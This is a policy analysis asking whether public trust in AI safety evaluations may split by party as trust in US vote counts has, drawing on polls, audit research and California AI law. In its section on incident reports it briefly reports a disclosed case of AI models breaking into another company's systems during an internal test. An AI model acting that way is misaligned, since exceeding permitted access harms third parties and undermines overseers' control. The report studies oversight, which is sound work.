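# Will public trust in AI safety evaluations divide by party, as trust in elections has?

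## What is being compared, and how a party divide is measured

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. Outside organizations run a few of the tests, the federal government has run its own testing center since 2023, and some states now require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Very few people can repeat the tests, so most have to decide whether to believe the results, much as they do with elections. In the United States, belief in election results depends a good deal on a person's party and on which side won last. Political scientists have tracked that dependence since the disputed presidential election of 2000. The record for AI covers only a few years, so the election research is the obvious place to look for what might happen next.

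### Evaluations, certifications and incident reports

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behavior, with a reported result. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from a Washington think tank, distinguishes between testing whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended and testing what it can do. To test a model's abilities in biology, for example, a company might ask it multiple-choice questions, or describe a failed laboratory experiment and ask what went wrong, then compare its answers with those of human experts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, has cataloged tests of this sort from companies' system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. Some of the virology testing came from SecureBio, an outside organization.

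But the developer usually issues the result. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part with each new frontier model (roughly, a model trained with an enormous amount of computing power). They may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

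Readers can check whether a company has published a safety evaluation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether a published test was any good or its score correct.

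A safety certification is an organization's statement that a model has met a specified safety standard. Such certification is still mostly at the planning stage. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a California law, signed in September 2026, under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. Developers do not have to use these organizations, but those that do may pay them market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the verdict. The state disclaims any endorsement of the models. The public will be able to read the criteria for becoming a verifier, but the law does not require anyone to publish the evidence behind a verdict.

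An incident report is an account of harm, or of a near miss, involving an AI system. Some are public announcements, such as OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Others go to an authority. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger.

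The public will see little of what companies file there. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records act, and from 2027 the office will produce only an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary for the legislature and the governor. The definition of an incident is also narrow, and most of it concerns death, injury or catastrophe. California officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI. So hearing of no incidents does not mean there were none. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

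### Election results

An election result is subject to far more established procedures than an AI safety evaluation. State law governs American elections, but counties, or towns in parts of the country, mostly run them. Local officials count the ballots and check the totals, then a designated official or board certifies the result, formally declaring it complete and correct. A post-election audit of procedures or a sample of ballots often follows the count. According to the MIT Election Lab, all but five states require some review of how the machines tabulated the votes.

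People who vote in person see the polling place, equipment and staff, and can look up their precinct's published totals. Nobody can trace a secret ballot into the total, and nobody watches the whole country's count. Consistent with this difference, Stewart (2022), in *Trust in Elections*, found that Americans are much more confident about their own vote than about votes nationwide, and attributed the high confidence in their own vote to good experiences at the polls.

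AI has no real equivalent of the polling place. People who use a chatbot every day have direct experience of it, but asking for recipes and help with email will not show them whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nearly everyone has to judge the findings that matter most here without direct experience, as voters do when they think about the count in a distant state.

### Trust and trustworthiness

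Stewart distinguishes between whether an election is trustworthy and whether the public trusts it. An election is trustworthy to the degree that a reasonable, impartial observer would agree that the declared winner won and that officials followed the rules. Trust is the public's own conclusion, which people base on what they have seen, what friends and neighbors tell them, and what politicians and the media say about the result.

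In 2020, changes in trust did not track the evidence about whether the election was sound. As soon as the result was known, the share of Republicans expressing high confidence in the election's fairness fell from 46 to 25 percent, while the Democratic share rose from 54 to 84 percent. Georgia later checked its presidential count with a risk-limiting audit, which keeps sampling ballots until the chance of confirming a wrong winner is below a set limit. The audit upheld the result, but it came too late to explain either change. Official bodies at all levels of government also examined the evidence and rejected the claims of fraud. The evidence supported the Democrats' conclusion, but it did not cause their rise in confidence that week.

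A party gap in trust does not show which party is right. An impartial observer can usually settle a dispute over a modern American vote count by checking paper records, but may have no way to settle one over an AI safety evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written by researchers from universities and from AI testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research, starts from the premise that outsiders "lack reliable ways to judge" whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Someone who doubts a company's safety evaluation may therefore be reasoning well, while someone who believes it may be right only by luck. This is an important difference from the 2020 election, and it means that low trust in an AI evaluation is not necessarily a problem to fix.

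### The party gap and three patterns of distrust

The party gap is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, in percentage points. If 70 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans trust a finding, the gap is +20; if the shares are reversed, it is −20. The gap leaves out independents. It also depends on which answers the pollster counts, since counting only "very confident" can give quite a different gap from counting "very" and "somewhat" together. In a simple random sample with 500 people from each party, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about 6 points either way, so a move from +10 to +14 between two such polls may be only sampling error.

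Commentators use the word "polarization" for at least three different things. The invented numbers below show the percentage of Democrats (D) and Republicans (R) who trust the same imaginary safety test under three presidents in a row.

| Pattern (invented numbers) | Republican president | Democratic president | Republican president again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust falls in every party | D 60, R 60 (gap 0) | D 50, R 50 (gap 0) | D 40, R 40 (gap 0) |
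| A lasting gap opens | D 60, R 60 (gap 0) | D 70, R 40 (gap +30) | D 70, R 40 (gap +30) |
| The gap reverses with power | D 40, R 65 (gap −25) | D 65, R 40 (gap +25) | D 40, R 65 (gap −25) |

In the top row, trust has fallen by a third for reasons unrelated to party. A better test or a better record might restore it. The middle row resembles how Americans view several familiar institutions. The *Introduction* (2022) to an issue of the journal *Daedalus* describes Republicans as especially likely to trust the police, religion and business, and Democrats as more trusting of the press, organized labor and public schools. Those attachments need not change with each election. In the bottom row, each party trusts the test when its own president is in office. If the parties are of equal size, the national average stays at 52.5 percent, so the average alone would hide these shifts.

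As the middle column shows, a poll taken only under the Democratic president would find gaps of +30 and +25, which are too close to distinguish in an ordinary survey. Distinguishing a lasting gap from one that reverses requires polling across at least one change of power, preferably two.

### Why the two parties answer differently

The winner-loser effect is the rise in trust among supporters of the winning side and the fall among supporters of the losing side. On its own, it produces the reversing pattern. The rise and fall need not be equal, however. *Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* reviews earlier research which found that after the 2016 election, Trump's supporters grew more confident while the confidence of Clinton's voters did not change.

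Party leaders also signal to their supporters what to think, which political scientists call a party cue. Cues and winning can affect trust in opposite ways. In 2016, Donald Trump called the system rigged, which would lower his supporters' trust, and then won, which would raise it. Sinclair, Smith and Tucker used that election to test the two explanations against each other in *It's Largely a Rigged System*. In 2020, the losing candidate was also the one alleging fraud, so the cue and the loss would both lower his supporters' trust, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

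People can engage in motivated reasoning without a leader prompting them. They readily accept evidence they like and pick apart evidence they dislike, often without noticing. *Own-Party Bias*, a study of how voters judge their own party's election results, suggests that such bias may contribute to a refusal to accept defeat, particularly among those who know least about politics.

Some of the gap in a poll may come from expressive responding, which is giving a survey answer to show loyalty to a side rather than to state a belief. Researchers have argued that it accounts for a good part of the political misinformation that people endorse in surveys. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested for it by encouraging people to answer honestly and by letting them bet on predictions that followed from the election fraud claim. They concluded that nearly everyone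 who endorsed the claim believed it, though about half of the believers were less than certain.

This report later refers to conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles whose features vary at random, to show how much each feature affects their choices. A researcher might show people pairs of imaginary AI testing bodies that differ in who funds them, who appoints their heads and whether they publish their methods, and see whether Democrats and Republicans choose differently.

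### Four questions for every case

An election result always helps one party, and the winner-loser effect requires a winner. A high score on a virology test helps neither party. That could change if, say, a president ran for reelection on having made AI safe, or if a bad evaluation held back a company that one party favored.

Trust in an institution may depend partly on whether political leaders attack it. Distrust can spread without such attacks, but Stewart doubts that explaining procedures to the public can achieve much while trusted politicians gain from undermining trust. Most AI evaluations have so far been too obscure to interest politicians, so the public has received few cues from politicians about them. It is unclear how well trust formed without those cues would survive a political campaign.

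Elections and AI safety evaluations differ in how easily the public can check them. "The public" here includes journalists, academics and party lawyers, since few voters will ever count ballots themselves. Paper ballots let these people recheck the result. The material needed to check an AI evaluation often stays inside the company, and in one federal program even the standard for judging models is secret. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes the June 2026 executive order that set up this program, a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities.

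Elections and AI safety evaluations differ in who chooses the checkers. Thousands of local offices, some run by Republicans and some by Democrats, share the job of checking elections. Under most of the verification schemes that states have considered, AI developers would select and pay their own certifiers, an arrangement the Institute for Law & AI criticizes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also made a voluntary pledge to the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the classified assessment, by contrast, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The president nominates the director,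 so a change of president can change who does the checking.

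## Confidence in the American vote count, 2000 to 2026

Pollsters have asked Americans about the accuracy of the vote count since 2000, and the winning candidate's party has tended to be more confident in it. After each of George W. Bush's two victories, Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to be confident that their own vote was counted accurately. Democrats became the more confident party when Barack Obama won in 2008, and the gap widened in 2012. In 2016 Republican confidence rose and Democratic confidence fell. In 2020 Democrats were 32 points more likely than Republicans to be confident, the widest gap in the series. MIT Election Lab compiled the series from commercial polls and, from 2008 on, a dedicated post-election survey. The national average barely changed over the six elections.

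Whether a voter's side won or lost explains confidence in the count far better than anything else researchers have studied, though six elections are a small sample. Legislators often defend strict voter ID laws as a way to raise public confidence, but MIT Election Lab reports no correlation between adopting such laws and increased confidence. Voters who have trouble at the polling place lose some confidence, but this effect is smaller than that of winning or losing.

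### "My vote" and "votes nationwide"

The figures above concern people's own votes, where confidence is highest. In one large survey before the 2020 election, MIT Election Lab found that 38 percent of respondents were very confident their own vote would count as they intended, 35 percent were very confident about votes in their county or community, 29 percent about votes in their state, and 15 percent about votes across the country. After the election, the share very confident about their own vote was 61 percent, so a poll taken in October is not directly comparable with one taken in late November.

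People can express much less confidence when the question is vaguer. Just before the 2016 election, 69 percent of Gallup's respondents were confident that votes across the country would be accurately cast and counted, but only 30 percent in the same poll expressed confidence in the "honesty of elections". MIT Election Lab points out that anyone can find a survey to support either the claim that Americans trust their elections or the claim that they don't.

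The party gap also depends on question wording. The +32 gap in 2020 was for the question about people's own votes. Asked about the fairness of that election, 84 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans were highly confident, a gap of +59. A poll about AI safety evaluations can't ask about anything equivalent to a person's own vote, so its questions will resemble those about the whole country, where party differences are usually larger.

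### The UC San Diego surveys

A group at UC San Diego has tracked confidence in elections since 2022. For *How Did Trust in Elections Change After the 2024 Presidential Contest?*, Kousser, Prather and colleagues asked people before and after the election how confident they were about their own vote, and how confident they were "that votes nationwide will be/were counted as voters intend". A year later, for *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024* (2026), they asked about the national count in the coming midterms. The table shows the percentage in each party who were very or somewhat confident in the national count.

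| Dates of survey | Which count | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–4, 2024 | The coming presidential election | 89 | 54 | +35 |
| November 13–19, 2024 | The presidential election just held | 77 | 82 | −5 |
| December 19, 2025 – January 12, 2026 | The coming midterms | 64 | 65 | −1 |

(The first of the two reports puts the gap before the election at 32 points, but the percentages in its own table make it 35.)

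The gap between the parties moved 40 points in the roughly two weeks between the first two surveys. This follows the pattern in which the gap reverses when power changes hands, although a wide Democratic lead gave way to only a narrow Republican one. If each party made up about a third of the 4,905 people in the second survey, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 3 points, so the Republican lead was probably real but small.

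In the second step, by contrast, confidence fell by 13 points among Democrats, 17 among Republicans and 16 among independents, while the gap between the parties hardly changed. Some of the fall may come from changes in the survey. The November survey asked about a finished count and the winter survey about a future one, and people tend to be warier of a count that has not happened yet. The group had also switched online survey firms.

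The survey taken before the 2024 election is a fairer comparison for the winter survey, since both asked about a coming count. Between the two, confidence fell 25 points among Democrats and rose 11 among Republicans, so the gap again seems to shift with which party holds power. Other pollsters who asked about coming elections found much the same. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 58 percent of Democrats were confident in July that the midterms would be fair and accurate, down from 77 percent in 2024 and 81 percent in 2022. Republican confidence rose from 46 percent in 2022 and 47 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, according to Baptist News Global. AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) gives the share of registered voters polled who had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the count. Between 2022 and October 2026, that share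 fell from 75 to 55 percent among Democrats and rose from 26 to 38 percent among Republicans.

So the long decline in confidence among Democrats does not seem to be only disappointment at losing in 2024. About nine in ten Democratic voters told AP's pollsters that a president trying to influence elections was a major problem. One Republican voter who had worried about fraud before the 2024 election felt better in 2026 because he thought Trump's threats would keep officials honest. Both reactions concern who holds power during the count, which is slightly different from who won the last election. Trust that depends on who holds power carries over more easily to AI, because a federal testing body answers to an administration even though its tests have no winner.

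Although the gap between the parties was near zero that winter, they distrusted different parts of the election system. Kousser and colleagues found that 50 percent of Republicans distrusted the count of mail ballots, against 20 percent of Democrats. Half of Democrats distrusted the way states draw congressional districts, against a third of Republicans. Fifty percent of Democrats said that immigration officers at polling places would make them less confident in the local count, while 48 percent of Republicans said it would make them more confident. Parties with the same level of trust can hold it for different reasons, so a single event can push them apart.

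### After the 2026 midterms

The parties were still fairly close just before the midterms. ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026) reports an October poll in which 76 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans were confident in the accuracy of the count, a gap of 8 points. The gap widened again after Democrats won both houses of Congress.

The best evidence comes from the States United Democracy Center, a group that supports state officials on election matters, because it interviewed the same 1,222 people before and after the election. In its *Survey*, published in December 2026, the share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56 to 73 percent. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34 to 39 percent. If the share of confident Republicans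 fell by about as much, the gap widened by about 22 points, roughly half as much as it moved in November 2024. The sample included perhaps 400 Republicans, so the 5-point change could be partly due to chance.

A much larger Pew survey does not compare the same people's views before and after the election, but it shows how the partisan divide varies by question. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, describes a sample of 10,247 adults, of whom 7,692 said they had voted. The percentages below, from *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026), compare people who voted for Democratic and Republican House candidates, who were not necessarily members of those parties.

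| Positive answers after the 2026 midterms | Democratic House voters | Republican House voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The way elections were run nationwide | 97 | 63 | +34 |
| The national count of polling-place ballots | 97 | 76 | +21 |
| The national count of mail and absentee ballots | 94 | 44 | +50 |
| The count of one's own ballot | 98 | 81 | +17 |

Among the same voters in the same week, the gap ranges from +17 to +50. It is widest for mail ballots, which Trump had tried to restrict by executive order that year. The share of Republican voters who trusted the mail count, 44 percent, is close to the 41 percent that Pew found after the 2022 midterms. If politicians attacked one kind of AI evaluation, the parties might well split over that kind and still agree about the rest. A poll about "AI testing" in general would then poorly reflect both the split and the agreement.

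### Why one side moves further

Two studies besides the UC San Diego surveys also found that Republicans' confidence changed much more than Democrats' in November 2024. The political scientist Joshua Clinton interviewed tens of thousands of registered voters between mid-October and mid-December, and found that Republican confidence in the national count rose by 31 points while Democratic confidence fell by 12 (*Contingent Confidence*, 2025). In Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (2025), Soler and Schaffner describe a panel that followed 6,175 adults from 2020. The share who agreed that American elections are fair rose from 28 to 55 percent among Trump's supporters and fell by 8 points from 82 percent among Kamala Harris's.

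The three studies differ on where the parties ended up. Republicans were slightly more trusting on the UC San Diego question, Clinton found the parties almost level, and Harris's supporters were still about 19 points more trusting in the Good Authority panel. But the gap moved by a similar amount in each study (40, 43 and 35 points). This is a good reason for anyone planning to track trust in AI evaluations to pick a question early and keep asking it.

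In the other elections, the winners' confidence changed more than the losers', whichever party won, which suggests that Republicans' trust does not simply depend more on winning than Democrats' does. In 2016 only Trump supporters' confidence changed. In 2020 Democrats won and their confidence rose by 30 points, while Republicans' fell by 21. In 2026 Democrats won again, and their confidence again changed more than Republicans'.

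Part of this may be general relief once an election is over. Independents' confidence rose by 8 points in the UC San Diego surveys of November 2024. Subtracting those 8 points from each party's change leaves Republicans up 20 and Democrats down 20. The partisan effects are probably not that symmetrical. After the 2026 midterms, States United found that independents' confidence was roughly steady and that the winners' confidence still moved further than the losers'.

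Another possible explanation is that Republicans, who started at 54 percent, had more room to rise than Democrats, who started at 89. This may well have made the Republican recovery larger, but it cannot explain why Democrats fell so little, since they had plenty of room to fall. The 2026 midterms also fit this explanation poorly, because most polls beforehand showed the parties fairly close in confidence.

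The asymmetry also depends on when measurement ends. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters’ Confidence in Elections* reports the share of people very confident in the count of their own 2024 vote. Among Republicans, it rose from 27 percent in October 2024 to 52 percent in December and stayed there. Among Democrats, it fell from about two-thirds to 55 percent after the election, then to 45 percent by March 2025. Over the five months, Republicans gained 25 points and Democrats lost about 22. Democrats seem to have reacted more slowly to losing than Republicans did to winning, unless the new administration's first months caused part of the Democratic decline.

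Confidence may also depend on what the losing side's leaders do. In 2024, Harris conceded promptly, and Democratic leaders defended the process before and after the election. Clinton found twice as many Democrats expressing confidence after losing in 2024 as Republicans after losing in 2020. Among the almost 1,400 local officials and politicians Clinton also surveyed, Democrats' confidence hardly changed. So losing does not have to reduce trust, at least among people who know the process or have absorbed their party's defense of it. But 2020 and 2024 differed in many other ways, including the pandemic, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a concession.

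Parks (2026), in *Trump initially accepted the midterm results*, reports that fewer than half of Republicans considered the 2026 midterms free and fair, despite Trump's initial acceptance. Yet States United measured only a small fall in Republican confidence. Trump's acceptance may have limited the fall without repairing existing distrust. Midterms may also matter less to people. After the 2022 midterms, agreement that elections are fair rose by 7 points among people who later supported Harris and 2 points among those who later supported Trump, according to Good Authority.

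### What fraud claims do on their own

Outside an experiment, leaders' claims and election results arrive together. Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, separated them by showing people real tweets from after the 2018 midterms, in which Trump and other prominent Republicans had alleged fraud without evidence. The researchers assigned 4,283 people at random to one of four groups:

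- tweets that had nothing to do with politics;
- four tweets alleging fraud;
- the same four and another four like them;
- the first four, along with four fact-checks from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and *The New York Times*.

Everyone then answered seven questions about elections, which the researchers combined into one measure of confidence. Seeing four tweets about fraud lowered confidence by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Eight tweets lowered it by 0.17, but the difference is too small to show that more tweets had a larger effect. Among Republicans, eight tweets lowered confidence by 0.27 standard deviations, and among people who approved of Trump, by 0.34. Confidence did not fall significantly among Democrats.

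On the four-point confidence questions that both this experiment and the UC San Diego surveys used, 0.27 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point. After Trump's victory in 2024, his supporters' average on the UC San Diego questions rose by 0.53 points. A few minutes of exposure to eight tweets therefore lowered confidence by roughly half as much as Trump's victory raised it among his supporters. The comparison is rough, and the researchers measured the effect immediately, when it was likely to be strongest, but outside the experiment people encountered claims like these for years.

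Republicans who saw four tweets alleging fraud lost 0.18 standard deviations of confidence, whether or not they also saw the fact-checks. But the claims had almost no effect on support for democracy.

I would not lean too hard on the comparison between parties.

Berlinski and colleagues preregistered a plan to group Democrats with independents, but separated them after finding that the two groups responded differently. When participants saw only four tweets, the difference between Democrats and Republicans was too small to measure. No participants saw fraud claims by Democrats, so the experiment doesn't show whether Democrats would respond the same way to their own leaders.

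The experiment makes it plausible that years of fraud claims had reduced Republicans' confidence to the low level at which it started in 2024. It fits less well with 2016. Berlinski and colleagues note that Trump's voters did not measurably lose confidence before that election, despite his talk of fraud, while Democrats gained some. Perhaps such claims have little effect on supporters who expect to win, or perhaps they lower confidence only after a defeat.

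The timing in 2024 also suggests that the result itself affected confidence, apart from leaders' messages. Clinton's surveys included about 2,000 interviews a day around Election Day, and Republican confidence jumped as soon as the television networks projected Trump's victory. Opinions that follow leaders' messages usually change more gradually. Republicans had also spent months hearing slogans such as "Too Big to Rig", which implied that the other side would cheat and that only a large margin could overcome the cheating. But the messages changed almost as quickly as opinions did. States United found that fraud claims from officials who had made them for years nearly disappeared after Trump won. Clinton accepts that the surveys cannot separate the two influences and treats the change as their combined effect.

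In Clinton's panel of 6,000 voters, interviewed in both October and December, people who felt much warmer toward their own party than toward the other were the most likely to change their confidence in the count. Republicans in this group became more confident and Democrats less. The effect was modest, at 5 or 6 points for each standard deviation of the difference in warmth. But one would expect these committed partisans to change the least if they had simply kept believing what their leaders had told them all year.

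The closest equivalent to election night for federal AI testing is a new president taking office. If public trust in the tests behaves like trust in the vote count, it should change suddenly then, before the new officials have tested anything, and change most among the strongest partisans.

### Whether people mean what they tell pollsters

When confidence jumps overnight, with no new information about how officials count votes, it suggests that people are cheering for their party rather than reporting what they believe. Graham and Yair's tests of the 2020 fraud claim suggest otherwise, since nearly all the people who endorsed the claim believed it, though many were unsure.

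That uncertainty helps explain the swings, because people who are unsure can change their minds sincerely and quickly. Most of the Trump supporters who changed their answers in 2024 moved only part of the way from firm distrust to firm trust. In the Good Authority panel, the share who strongly disagreed that elections are fair fell from 18 to 4 percent, and the share who somewhat agreed rose from 22 to 45 percent. Only 11 percent strongly agreed, even after Trump had won.

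The change can even follow logically from what they already believe. Someone who believes that cheating happens and always helps Democrats has reason to see a Democratic victory as evidence of cheating and a Republican victory as evidence that there wasn't much this time. That belief may be wrong, but the person is sincere. Someone who thought that AI companies rigged their safety tests to please one party could reason about test results in the same way.

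Other changes in confidence are harder to explain as sincere inference. The share of Democrats very confident in the count of their own 2024 vote fell by another 10 points between the end of 2024 and March 2025, although officials had finished counting those votes months before. Some of those Democrats may have been reporting how they felt about the government. Graham and Yair's tests also concerned people who endorsed a claim of fraud, so they offer little guidance on how much of the *winners'* confidence is sincere.

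This suggests that polls are a fairly good guide to the direction of people's views but a much weaker guide to their strength. A fall from 89 to 77 percent probably means that some Democrats really began to doubt the count, but it does not mean that they would act on it. Clinton argues that the reasons behind low confidence may matter less for the health of a democracy than the fact that people express it. That seems right for elections, where losers have to accept the result, but less clearly right for AI evaluations, where the practical issue is whether people use a system, avoid it or vote to regulate it.

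Berlinski and colleagues suggest asking questions with more at stake, such as whether people would pay higher taxes for more secure elections. A poll about AI could ask whether people would accept a higher price or a later release for a model that outsiders had tested. Those stakes would give people less reason to answer only to support their side.

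## Post-election audits and who believes them

The usual response to doubts about a vote count is to check it. In a tabulation audit, the best-known kind, auditors check whether the votes on a sample of ballots match the original count. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post Election Tabulation Audit Overview* (2024) says these audits are meant to make sure the outcome is correct and to build trust in the voting process. Statisticians have worked out in detail how well audits confirm outcomes, but evidence about their effect on trust is much newer. MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Election Audits* (2023) noted that almost nobody had yet tested whether audits raise trust, or which features of an audit matter to the public.

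### How many ballots to check

In a fixed-percentage audit, state law sets the share of precincts, machines or ballots to be checked. Officials pick them at random, count those votes again and compare the totals. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) lists typical shares: 1 percent in California, Kansas and Texas, 2 to 3 percent in Nevada, about 4 percent in Washington, at least 5 percent in Wisconsin, and 10 percent of voting districts in Connecticut. Oregon checks 10 percent of precincts when a race is close enough, but most states ignore the margin. A county with a million ballots and a 1 percent rule checks about 10,000 whether the race was a landslide, where a few hundred would be enough, or a near tie, where 10,000 may be far too few.

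A risk-limiting audit takes the margin into account. Officials choose a risk limit, the highest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong winner, such as 5 percent. They sample ballots until they meet that limit, and if they can't meet it, they count every ballot by hand.

*Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) uses an invented contest in which Priya has 50,000 votes, Shyam 30,000 and Ramith 20,000. Priya reportedly has 62.5 percent of the ballots cast for either her or Shyam, the runner-up. In a tie, she would have 50 percent. The auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. A ballot for Priya is 1.25 times as likely under the reported result as under a tie (62.5 ÷ 50), so they multiply the score by 1.25. A ballot for Shyam is 0.75 times as likely (37.5 ÷ 50), so they multiply it by 0.75. Ballots for Ramith don't change this score.

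The auditors can stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5 percent risk limit. If Priya had not beaten Shyam, the score would have at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever getting that high. A separate score for Priya against Ramith also has to reach 20, but her lead over him is larger, so that score usually gets there sooner. The audit would be over after 14 ballots if they were all for Priya, but real samples are mixed. If the reported totals are right, the auditors would need 123 ballots on average.

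Statisticians call this method ballot polling. For a race between two candidates, *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) gives an approximation for the average number of ballots:

average sample ≈ 2 × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ margin²

With a 5 percent risk limit, the sample size is about 6 divided by the square of the margin. The 6 is approximately twice the natural logarithm of 20, which is 1 ÷ 0.05.

| Margin of victory | Margin squared | Average sample at a 5 percent risk limit |
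|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | about 600 ballots |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | about 2,400 ballots |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | about 15,000 ballots |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | about 60,000 ballots |

Auditors need four times as many ballots to detect a lead half as large, because the error in a random sample shrinks only with the square root of its size. The number of votes cast does not affect the sample size needed, provided the sample is a small part of the total, so a state with ten million voters needs no larger sample than a state with one million.

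These are averages, and an audit that started with this many ballots would finish without more sampling only a bit more than half the time. To have roughly a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round, officials would draw two to four times as many. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) lists sample sizes for the states' presidential margins. With the standard method, Alabama's margin of about 29 points requires 122 ballots, and Florida's margin of 1.24 points requires about 65,000. A more efficient stopping rule cuts the Florida figure to about 47,000. In even closer races, sampling is no longer worth the effort. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 points. The formula gives an average of more than a million ballots for that margin, and officials there counted all five million or so by hand.

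Auditors can use far smaller samples if the voting machines record how they read each ballot. In this method, called ballot comparison, auditors compare each sampled ballot with its own record. In 2020, Denver needed to check only 523 of its 393,826 ballots to meet a 4 percent risk limit.

Both methods assume that the stored paper ballots are the ones voters cast. The Center for Election Innovation & Research's *How do post-election audits boost confidence in election results?* describes the procedural audits officials use to check this, which include confirming that they can account for every ballot. But an audit of the count can't establish that everyone who voted was eligible, so someone who thinks that noncitizens voted in large numbers has no reason to change their mind when an audit finds that the machines counted correctly.

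### Small samples are hard to believe

A risk-limiting audit may need to check only 600 ballots, which doesn't sound like enough. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, tested how people react to the number. In March 2021 they described an invented election to 105 people living in the United States, with about 3 million voters and a margin that varied at random from zero to 20 points. They briefly explained that officials would run a risk-limiting audit and asked whether it would strengthen the participant's confidence in the result. They then asked how many ballots the auditors should check, gave the actual number, and asked about confidence again.

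Before hearing the number, 70 percent of participants said the audit would strengthen their confidence, but 44 percent said so afterward. The share who said no rose from 17 to 45 percent, and a third of participants switched from a positive answer to a negative one. Nearly all who said no at the end said their reason was that the sample was too small.

The sample sizes were small, from 51 to 2,372 ballots, because the researchers assumed the ballot-comparison method. The median participant wanted to check 6.9 percent of the ballots, or about 200,000. Of the 83 people who gave a usable answer, only 5 asked for a sample as small as the real one, and 12 wanted a full recount. The drop in confidence was not noticeably smaller among people who heard one of the larger numbers. Perhaps people see every sample under a tenth of a percent as equally tiny. If so, ballot polling might not do much better,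 since even 15,000 ballots would be only half a percent of this electorate.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The study had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked the same question twice. The participants were online volunteers, probably younger and better educated than the public. The wording they read was also slightly inaccurate. A 1 percent risk limit means that if the declared winner had really lost, the audit would have at most a 1 percent chance of missing the mistake, but participants read that the auditors were "99% certain" of the outcome. A few said they didn't believe the 99 percent figure, though probably for a different reason.

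Before hearing the number, 20 of the 23 registered Republicans and 33 of the 50 Democrats said the audit would strengthen their confidence. Afterward, only 9 Republicans and 25 Democrats said so. The drop appears much steeper among Republicans, but with only 23 of them this is weak evidence, and the difference between the parties at the end was not statistically significant.

Participants were more reassured if the sample size came from a scientific paper that anyone could read, from independent experts or from an agreement among all the parties in the election. Dalela and colleagues suggest that officials check more ballots than the mathematics requires, or run separate audits in each county, which also means checking more ballots. Explaining the method may help too. Verified Voting's *Bridging the knowledge gap* describes a March 2024 survey of 800 likely voters. Support for risk-limiting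 audits was broad once people learned about them, and it rose notably among Republicans and independents. However, Verified Voting campaigns for such audits, and its summary does not give the size of the increase.

### What auditors found in 2020, and what people heard about

Audits of the 2020 election gave people good reason to trust the count. In *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) gathered all the available results of tabulation audits, from 856 local and regional governments in 27 states. These audits covered about 6.2 percent of the votes for Donald Trump and 6.9 percent of those for Joe Biden, and shifted the net presidential count by about 0.007 percent. Biden's margin in Arizona, one of the closest states, was roughly forty times as large as that shift. Errors in other contests were about as small as in the presidential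 race.

These findings appeared in May 2025, four and a half years after the 2020 election. Nobody collects audit results nationally, and some states hardly publish them. According to Jaffe and colleagues, Pennsylvania gave its audit results for that election only to the media, and Indiana neither announced its results nor gave them to journalists.

So most people had little chance of learning what the auditors had found, and their guesses were a long way off. When Jaffe and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2023, most Republicans thought that officials miscount more than 5 percent of ballots on average. Only 13 percent of Republicans gave the realistic answer, less than 1 percent, as did most Democrats. (The 0.007 percent is a net figure, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, but that can't account for a difference of this size.)

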